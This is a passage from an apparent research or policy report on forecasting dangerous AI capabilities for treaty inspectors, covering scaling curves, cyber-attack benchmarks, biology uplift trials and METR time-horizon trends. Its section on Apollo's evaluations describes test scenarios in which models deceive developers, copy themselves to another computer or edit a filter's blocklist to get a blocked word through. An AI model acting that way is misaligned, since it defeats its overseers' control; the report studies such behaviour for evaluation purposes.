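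An average can also conceal the change that matters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* points out that two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts some pieces of text much better and others much worse. For example, a model might improve greatly on manuals for industrial equipment while its average loss over ordinary web pages hardly changes. The paper's neural network, which used the loss on each piece of text separately, predicted results better than a version that used only the average. Its ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%, which is close to the target.

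However, the method needs an early part of the curve. In the tests, the network used the model's scores on each task during the first 20% of training to predict the rest. If the model is still scoring at chance at that point, its scores contain almost no information about a later rise. The ordinary logistic curves in the comparison did worst on models with different training data, sizes and designs, which is the case that matters most for a treaty. Their errors there were around four times as large as on new runs of familiar models.

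### What a run of failures leaves open

If a model fails a simulated attack in all of 100 attempts, an inspector can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 3%. At a success rate of $p$, the chance of 100 failures is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%. This may be a useful ceiling on the current model's chance of success in a single attempt at the simulation.

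A string of zeros is much less useful for predicting how the next model will do. On a logistic curve, the distance from a 3% to a 50% success rate depends on how steep the curve is, which can't be estimated from zeros alone. The table below shows how much more compute a model would need, at a minimum, to reach 50%. The first two rows use the slopes that Ruan and colleagues fitted for unscrambling words and for three-digit subtraction. The last row is for a task of 50 independent steps, each of which improves as gradually as unscrambling words does.

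| Shape of the curve | After 0 successes in 100 | After 0 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual (unscrambling words) | 55 times | 800 times |
| Steep (three-digit subtraction) | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| Fifty gradual steps in a row | 6.7 times | 12 times |

If the curve is gradual, 100 failures would mean the danger is several years away at the pace at which developers have been adding compute. If it is steep, the same 100 failures might mean the danger is about a year away. The inspector can't tell from the failures which curve applies. Running the test ten times as often helps a great deal if the curve is gradual, but that is when the inspector least needs help.

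These figures are minimums, because the true success rate could be far lower than the tests can detect. A forecaster who has only zeros can therefore fit curves that rise next year, in ten years or never. Testing more weak models doesn't help, because they fail too. To choose between the curves, the forecaster needs observations in which weak models sometimes succeed.

### Making weak models succeed early

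Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task lets it rise above chance at an earlier stage of training than prompting alone does, and that more examples make this happen earlier still. If this shift follows a regular pattern, a forecaster can measure it in weak models and use it to estimate when a model will succeed with prompting alone.

They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Instead of training many models, they used checkpoints from different stages of one training run, since models with the same loss performed about the same. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of data and described the results with a bent line:

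$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B.$$

Here $L$ is the checkpoint's loss and $B$ is its score before the rise. As long as the loss is above $E$, the score stays at $B$. Below that point it rises with slope $A$. The bend $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k (\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

Snell and colleagues fitted $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the fine-tuned results, giving more weight to the smallest fine-tuning sets, which often had only a few hundred examples. They then set $D$ to the small number of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The formula gives the loss at which a model with no fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

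They tested this on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, a set of school mathematics problems and a test of grammatical judgement. On all four, the predicted bend came at a loss within 0.1 of the true value. A 0.1 difference in loss means about a 10% difference, on average, in the probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text. In some cases the prediction worked using models with only a quarter of the compute at which the rise began. The method also gives a probability for each possible location of the bend, and these probabilities were highest near the true location but had a fairly long tail.

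Compute has grown fourfold a year recently, so a factor of four gives roughly a year's notice. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed threefold each year, the notice would shrink to under seven months. That could still be enough time for a developer to prepare protections, although the factor of four is the best case rather than a typical one.

The method would be harder to apply to an attack on a power grid than to school mathematics. The inspector would need hundreds of examples of successful attacks, at least in simulation, and would have to make the model more dangerous to study it. Snell and colleagues also chose tasks on which large models were already known to succeed. They have not shown that the method wouldn't wrongly predict a rise on a task that models never learn, or that it works when even the fine-tuned models fail.

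The method has a further problem if the host state is the potential attacker. It forecasts when a model will succeed from a prompt by finding weaker models that already succeed after fine-tuning. A state can fine-tune its models too, so it already has the capability by the time the inspector has data to fit. The forecast therefore gives inspectors advance warning about amateurs who can only write prompts, but not about the state's own specialists.

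### Watching a skill form during training

Snell and colleagues ask how much better a model has to be before a skill appears, while Howe, in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (July 2026), asks when the skill will appear within one training run. Howe studied very small models. Most of the language experiments used two-layer networks and artificial languages, and he ran everything on a single consumer graphics card. He also checked public models with up to about a billion parameters.

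The skill is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, a model with this skill predicts "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. Researchers already knew that a simpler component, which lets the model look back at the preceding word, forms first. Howe measured that component throughout training and raised an alarm when the measurement passed a fixed level.

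He trained 30 models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so at step 6,500 some models had the skill and others did not, although all had the same design and had used the same compute. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and the order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models gained the skill. The training loss gave nearly the same ranking, but only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way.

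Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new settings. His forecast intervals, each 300 steps wide, contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 runs with a new language. They would have failed when the learning rate was halved, because the warning time more than doubled. A ratio worked better than a fixed number of steps, as the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. In a final test, intervals based on this ratio contained the true time in all five new runs.

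The other difficulty was false alarms. Howe designed a language in which looking back at the preceding word was useful in itself, then trained ten models that could not learn induction. The alarm went off for all ten. When he also required an early sign of the skill in the model's behaviour, it no longer went off for any of them.

This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual and measurable cause, but inspecting a large model would be much harder. Howe says that for most capabilities of concern nobody knows which component to watch, and that a leading laboratory has one run of its largest model instead of thirty. The laboratory also has no comparable models that are unable to learn the skill, which he needed to measure false alarms. And the inspector would have to look inside the host's model many times during training. If the host allowed this, there would be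 a chance to stop the run before the capability appeared, which no test of a finished model can offer.

### From zero to a quarter in hacking

Models recently went from complete failure to frequent success on chains of dangerous hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench, a private benchmark from the security company Irregular. Irregular designed it because models often do well at single hacking tasks but fail when they have to combine them. *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company bases each scenario on records of real incidents and builds a new network for it, with login pages, monitoring tools and simulated employees who may fall for a trick. The model has to plan an attack, move from machine to machine and recover when something goes wrong.

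GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, fitted that description. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it scored 86% on isolated network attacks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, but did not complete any scenarios. It often found a plausible way in, then lost track of its reasoning or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

Later models did much better. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the GPT-5.5 system card, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the scores other developers published by June. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the scores are comparable across developers.

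| Model | Developer | Share of attempts that completed the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |

The best score went from zero to more than a third in about four months or less, and OpenAI's models went from zero to 26% in two releases. Part of the rise may come from elicitation. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's coding software and a limit of 1,000 actions per attempt, but does not describe the set-up for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The zero is also imprecise, because Irregular does not give the number of attempts. If Irregular ran each of 11 scenarios once, a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all of them about one time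 in twelve.

The isolated tasks changed more gradually over the same period. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on network attacks and 92% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its score for avoiding detection was 54%, one point higher. A rough version of the 50-step calculation shows that gains of this size could produce the jump. A scenario made of ten network steps and ten exploitation steps, all independent, would have a success rate of

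$$0.86^{10} \times 0.72^{10} \approx 0.8\%$$

for the older model and

$$0.98^{10} \times 0.92^{10} \approx 35\%$$

for the newer one. Nobody should read much into how close this comes to the real scores. The isolated tasks are not the steps of the scenarios, and a scenario with several steps as hard as the evasion tasks would still defeat both models almost every time. Irregular's own explanation for the earlier failures was poor coherence over many stages, which the isolated tasks do not measure.

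AISI's results follow the same pattern. GPT-5.5 solved 67% of AISI's expert-level puzzles on the first attempt and GPT-5.4 solved 52%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI also tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 never completed it. AISI similarly described Claude Mythos Preview as showing continued improvement on single puzzles and significant progress on long attacks.

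OpenAI's own test gave only mixed warning of the rise on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The test has 15 simulated attacks and counts one as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of them but could not finish any CyScenarioBench scenario, so an inspector with access to both tests would have had reason to distrust its score of zero. With the next release, GPT-5.4, the pass rate on OpenAI's test fell slightly to 73%, while the CyScenarioBench score rose to 9%.

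The averages also don't show which attacks became possible. GPT-5.4 completed 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once, and GPT-5.5 completed 7. If the averages count all 11 equally, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 20% of its attempts at those 5, and GPT-5.5 in about 41% of its attempts at those 7. Much of the increase therefore came from greater reliability at attacks that were already possible.

This affects where a treaty should set its alarm. GPT-5.4 would have triggered an alarm set at the first completed scenario. If the alarm were set at an average of 10%, perhaps to avoid overreacting to a lucky run, GPT-5.4 would not have triggered it, because it averaged 9%, and the next OpenAI model in the table was already at 26%.

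## Whether precursor tasks are passed before the dangerous ones

An alarm that goes off when a model first completes a precursor scenario gives advance warning only if models can complete the scenario before they can carry out the real attack. Evaluators expect this order because they choose precursors that resemble parts of the dangerous task. If they later build a test closer to the dangerous task, they can run the same models on both and check whether models passed the precursor first.

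### Precursors of scheming

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares precursor tests for scheming with tests of scheming itself. Apollo built the precursor tests in May 2024 and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. It published the later tests in December 2024.

Some of the precursor tests measured self-reasoning, the ability to reason about oneself while doing a task. In one, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter blocks the word, and remove it from the filter's list. Other tests measured theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. For example, the model orders supplies for a party where the user will learn the sex of their baby. Two emails reveal the sex, so the model has to delete them and avoid mentioning it.

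In the scheming tests, the model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else. The tests measure whether it deceives or works against them, for instance by copying itself to another computer.

Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at each harder level. The easy version of the email task told the model about the filter and where to find its list of words, while the hard version mentioned neither. Apollo ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models.

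It first compared the scores with an index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for scheming, and only the first was statistically significant. General capability therefore accounts for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores (the squares of the correlations). The precursor tests may have mostly measured general capability, which only weakly predicts how a model will do on the scheming tests.

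Apollo then looked for pairs of thresholds that could serve as an alarm. One such pair would give the rule that no model averaging below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming. A model that broke this rule would be a miss. Apollo tried 100 pairs at every level of difficulty, combining ten thresholds for each kind of test. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was very high, as when 0.32 on the precursors was paired with 0.85 on scheming. Under that rule, a model that schemed in 80% of runs without triggering the alarm would not count as a miss. Many pairs with a precursor threshold at or above the scheming threshold had misses.

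Precursor scores also predicted scheming scores poorly in a linear fit. Apollo found the easy precursors somewhat useful as predictors and the hard ones neutral or misleading. Models mostly scored higher on the easy and medium precursors than on scheming, as expected if the precursor skills come first, but this did not hold for the hard precursors. Apollo's explanation is that the hard precursors often depend on a single unusual insight. For example, a model rarely has reason to suspect that something is altering its output, so even very capable models often failed to check and scored zero.

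Apollo considers the predictive power clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions, but warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few tests and a quick analysis. The scheming tests measure inclination as well as ability, because a model that could deceive its developers may not try to. This could explain why some models did well on the precursors but scored low on scheming. Lack of inclination could not explain a miss, where a model does poorly on the precursors but schemes anyway, because that model is evidently able to scheme.

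Even if all 22 models had been able to scheme and the precursor tasks had detected every one, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was below 5%, Apollo would have needed to test 59 models capable of scheming without a miss, and more if related models tend to fail in the same way.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The expected order held better in hacking. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must take control of all of it. AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles are a natural precursor, because each tests a kind of skill that such an attack combines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades the puzzles by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. The two lowest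 levels are for technical non-experts and apprentices, practitioner puzzles need three to ten years of experience in cybersecurity, and expert puzzles need more than ten.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, more than the 1 of 10 reported earlier for GPT-5.5.

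How useful the puzzles are as a warning depends on the level that triggers the alarm. No model could complete expert-level puzzles before April 2025, so an alarm triggered by the first success would have come at most 12 months before the attack. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview scores above 85% on apprentice-level puzzles and that several older models score in a similar range. Two of these older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026. The table compares these alarms with three others.

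| Alarm level | First reached | Warning before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any success on expert puzzles | April 2025 or later | Up to 12 months |
| Roughly 85% on apprentice puzzles | By February 2026 | About 2 months or more |
| Half the steps of the attack itself | By February 2026 | About 2 months or more |
| 90% on expert puzzles | Not reached by April 2026 | None |
| Nearly 100% on the longest puzzles | By Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | None |

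So models did well on the easier puzzles before any model completed the attack, but they still failed some of the hardest ones. Mythos Preview failed 27% of attempts at expert puzzles when it first took over the network. Success on the six longest puzzles, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, also came too late to give a warning. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five, but both models could also complete the attack. Relying on a two-month warning would also require frequent inspections, because an inspector who visits every three months has a one in three chance of missing a two-month window.

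Some models did worse in the attack than their puzzle results suggested. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with public weights, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but got less far in the network than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another open model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, more short puzzles would not show when a later model overcomes it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found a similar gap in other simulated networks, where models exploited real web flaws and moved through internal networks but struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in.

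The Last Ones can itself serve as a precursor for harder attacks. AISI later built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. It was published on 1 December, less than eight months after AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Models did complete the easier attack first, but AISI overestimated how long they would then take to complete the harder one.

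Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended, by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders. AISI's evidence therefore concerns the order in which models pass simulations, and the gap between the hardest simulation and a defended power grid is still unknown.

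### Written tests and laboratory work

In biology, models passed the easier tests, but the practical ability people feared did not clearly follow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. One written test in the field, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions written by experts in technical language. If such tests predicted practical help, a beginner with one of these models should do much better in a laboratory than a beginner without one.

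Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

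Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The models did help with some parts. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

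The small number of successes makes the main result imprecise. The success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore cannot exclude a modest benefit, but it is evidence against the large benefit one might expect from the written scores.

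Tests of planning on paper were also more alarming than the laboratory trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists an Anthropic trial in which people scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it at drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. Participants in the laboratory trial could use that model too.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Beginners may also fail to get good answers from a model or to recognise bad ones. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that an expert might have caught.

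The second reason makes the result less reassuring for a treaty inspector. A written test that overstates the danger from beginners might be accurate for a state's trained biologists, who know what to ask. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the trial as a worst case, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them.

### What false alarms cost

A ceiling is unsafe if a dangerous model stays below the alarm level. A harmless model that triggers the alarm causes a different problem. Using the same made-up rates as before, suppose 20 of 100 models could attack a power grid and the precursor test misses 10% of those 20. The inspector certifies two dangerous models as safe, no matter how many harmless ones trigger the alarm. The table shows what changes with the false alarm rate.

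| False alarm rate | Harmless models stopped | Harmless models certified | Dangerous models certified | Share of certified models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 56 | 2 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 2 | 20% |

A higher false alarm rate makes each certificate less trustworthy, because fewer harmless models receive one while the number of dangerous models that receive one stays the same. But if the precursor is necessary and the evaluators elicit it fully, the test misses no dangerous models, so every certificate is correct at any false alarm rate.

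The indirect effect of false alarms may matter more. In the second row, the host state has to halt 72 harmless models, so it has good reason to demand a higher alarm level. Raising the level would reduce false alarms but might let through more of the dangerous models. False alarms can also make a test useless, as Karnofsky warned about tests much easier than the dangerous task. Models now outscore experts on the written biology tests, so the inspector needs a harder test, such as the laboratory trial.

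### What makes a good precursor

A precursor test gives early warning only if the dangerous task requires the precursor skill and the test measures that skill without also requiring something rarer. Apollo had good reason to choose theory of mind, since a model can hardly deceive people without some idea of what they know. But a model could fail the hard email task because it never suspected a filter. Suppose a model suspects one in 2% of runs, and then completes the task 90% of the time. It scores about 2%, nearly the same as a model with no capacity for self-reasoning. If the evaluator mentions the filter, the model's score rises to 90%. An inspector can therefore guard against such misses by basing the alarm on the version with hints.

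Difficulty should also rise gradually, so that scores start to change well before a model can do the whole task. Scores on Apollo's easy and medium precursors were in the expected order 75.9% of the time, but scores on the medium and hard ones often did not differ, because many models scored zero on both. Counting completed steps also helps to detect partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's network attack, but it got halfway on average, completing 16 steps. In the laboratory trial, results on the 22 smaller steps revealed progress that was not visible in the completion rates.

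Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to measure how similar a proxy task is to a dangerous one. Experts would rate each task on 18 characteristics, grouped into thinking, subject knowledge, resources and risk. These include how complex the task is, how much biology it needs and how long it takes. With the ratings of two tasks in the lists $v_i$ and $v_j$, and a weight for each characteristic in $w$, the similarity is

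$$S = \frac{w^\top (v_i \odot v_j)}{|w^\top v_i|\,|w^\top v_j|},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A logistic curve then converts similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid:

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_0 - \beta_1 S}}.$$

In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, two biology tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They assumed the values of $\beta_0$ (0.75) and $\beta_1$ (1.59) for illustration, and these values are unsuitable for practical use. With them, a proxy with zero similarity would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula also needs correcting, because doubling every weight halves the result even though the tasks are the same. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the characteristics and weights still need testing.

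Their standard for a valid proxy is a larger problem for inferring a ceiling. The appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25 between proxy and target results, while the main text requires an $R^2$ above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. If scores on both tasks follow a bell curve, a model in the lower half on the proxy has a 42% chance of being in the upper half on the target at a correlation of 0.25, and a 33% chance at 0.5, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

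Correlation also treats misses and false alarms alike. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models are dangerous. Two very different tests would both have a correlation of 0.25 with danger:

| Test | Dangerous models that trigger the alarm | Harmless models that trigger the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 of 20 | 60 of 80 |
| Lax | 8 of 20 | 12 of 80 |

The cautious test could support a ceiling, but it raises many false alarms. The lax test misses 12 of the 20 dangerous models. A treaty standard for precursors should therefore set a maximum miss rate and treat the correlation as secondary.

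A related weakness is that similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two tasks models will pass first. The 18 suggested characteristics also leave out manual skill and dependence on a single insight, which mattered in the laboratory trial and in Apollo's tests. Experts could add both. The index might then help two rival states find pairs of harmless tasks that resemble a precursor and its dangerous target. The states could run many models on each pair and count the misses, but they would still have to extrapolate the miss rate for the dangerous task itself.

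## How trend forecasts fared against the models of 2025 and 2026

A forecast is easier to check than a precursor because its date eventually arrives and someone runs the test. Researchers published several dated forecasts and trend lines in 2025. More than a year of new models now shows how accurate they were, so an inspector who based a ceiling on one of them would know whether it held.

### From a release date to a score

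In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026 on three tests: SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems), Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering tasks in machine learning).

The developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training compute, so Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, and the rating to predict its score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. As in chess, a model gains points by winning, and more for beating a highly rated opponent. The predicted rating rises in a straight line with the release date, and the score follows the rating along the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used.

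Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to record-setting models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the S-shaped curve to every model, assuming that models with the same rating would get the same score whether or not they had set a record.

They tested the method on 38 existing models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process. They did this for six ordinary benchmarks and six routes, some of which used the main principal component of Ruan and colleagues instead of the Elo rating. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models in percentage points, measured as root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

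| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The principal component did best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo rating because nearly every leading model had one. Some periods in their check were only two months long, but the forecasts for January 2026 were made eleven months ahead, so the error of 9.5 points is a poor guide to how far off those forecasts might be.

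### What the models scored

Each forecast for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench came in two versions. The low-elicitation version assumed a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, limited to 50 messages. The high-elicitation version also used the best published results. The difference was large on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public software.

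| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high. The low-elicitation forecast was probably much too low, although Anthropic's set-up differed from the simple agent and let the model reason for longer.

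The benchmark may explain part of the overshoot. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, selecting ones that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed only those faulty problems would score about 84%, which is below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100%. If a treaty relied on a benchmark with the same fault, scores would level off early and models would seem to have reached a limit.

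The forecasts for Cybench were too low. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved about three quarters of the challenges with ten attempts at each. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them with 30 attempts. Anthropic left out a few of the challenges, and allowing several attempts raises the score. But an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and retry if it failed, so a score over several attempts is a reasonable measure of the danger.

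Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029. If 30 attempts are allowed, Claude Opus 4.6 reached that score two months before the range began. The range left much more room for a late result than for an early one. A forecast used as a ceiling should leave more room on the early side, because only an early result would show that the ceiling was too low.

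The paper contains two hints of what went wrong. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that people had put far less work into elicitation on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, which is why the two Cybench forecasts were so close together. That left more room for later improvement than the 11-point gap suggested. They also warned that progress might be faster than forecast, because their data came almost entirely from models built before developers began training them to reason at length.

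The forecast for RE-Bench was that agents would match the human experts' baseline around December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years is reasonable for a forecast based on eight models' scores, but an inspector could not use it to rule anything out for next year.

### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which uses a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80%. The tasks are mostly in software. The paper reported that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019.

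Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. If time horizons doubled every 207 days, the best model a year later would have had one of a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the range around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Even 5 hours is more than the 207-day trend predicted. The relevant figure for a ceiling is the upper end of the range, 66 hours, which METR could lower only by writing harder tasks.

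*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) updated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. It was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Predicted time horizon in September 2026 |
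|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours |

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecasts from the two slower trends were too low and the forecast from the fastest was slightly too high. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime.

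A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, had calculated the same rate and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of developers' compute. METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

The January update also changed the estimates for models that had not changed. METR had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. With the new tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mostly because the tasks had changed. If a treaty had limited time horizons to three hours, GPT-5 would have been legal in December and illegal in February. Two states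 would therefore have to agree on the limit, the tasks, and how long each task takes a person. METR had measured that time for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated it for the rest.

They would also have to agree on which models to measure. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that METR may skip some releases.

AISI had to revise its trend for hacking even sooner. It cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends. A ceiling based on the faster trend would have seemed cautious in February but soon proved too low.

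### Experts who made their own forecasts

Forecasts that didn't rely only on extrapolating trends were often too low as well. An expert panel predicted that models would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems, but they scored 33%. AISI also wrongly believed that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest simulated network.

AI research sped up more than some close observers expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR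 would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, projected that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months. METR's figure at that time was about a week. But thezvi thinks the acceleration of research at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario. A forecast can therefore be too high on one measure and too low on another, so an inspector would have to check the forecast for the particular capability that the treaty limits.

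### On trend in general and ahead in one field

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, has been much steadier. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025, and had found that the best models' scores were rising by 14 to 15 points a year. On that trend, the best model in September 2026 should have scored 165 or 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people when METR measured its time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it too was close to the index's trend. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, used this to argue that the model was very good at coding but not an important step towards more general intelligence.

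However, the trend had steepened before it became steady. Epoch AI compared several curves for four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the index and METR's time horizon. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Extending a straight line from the older models would also have given too low a forecast for the index.

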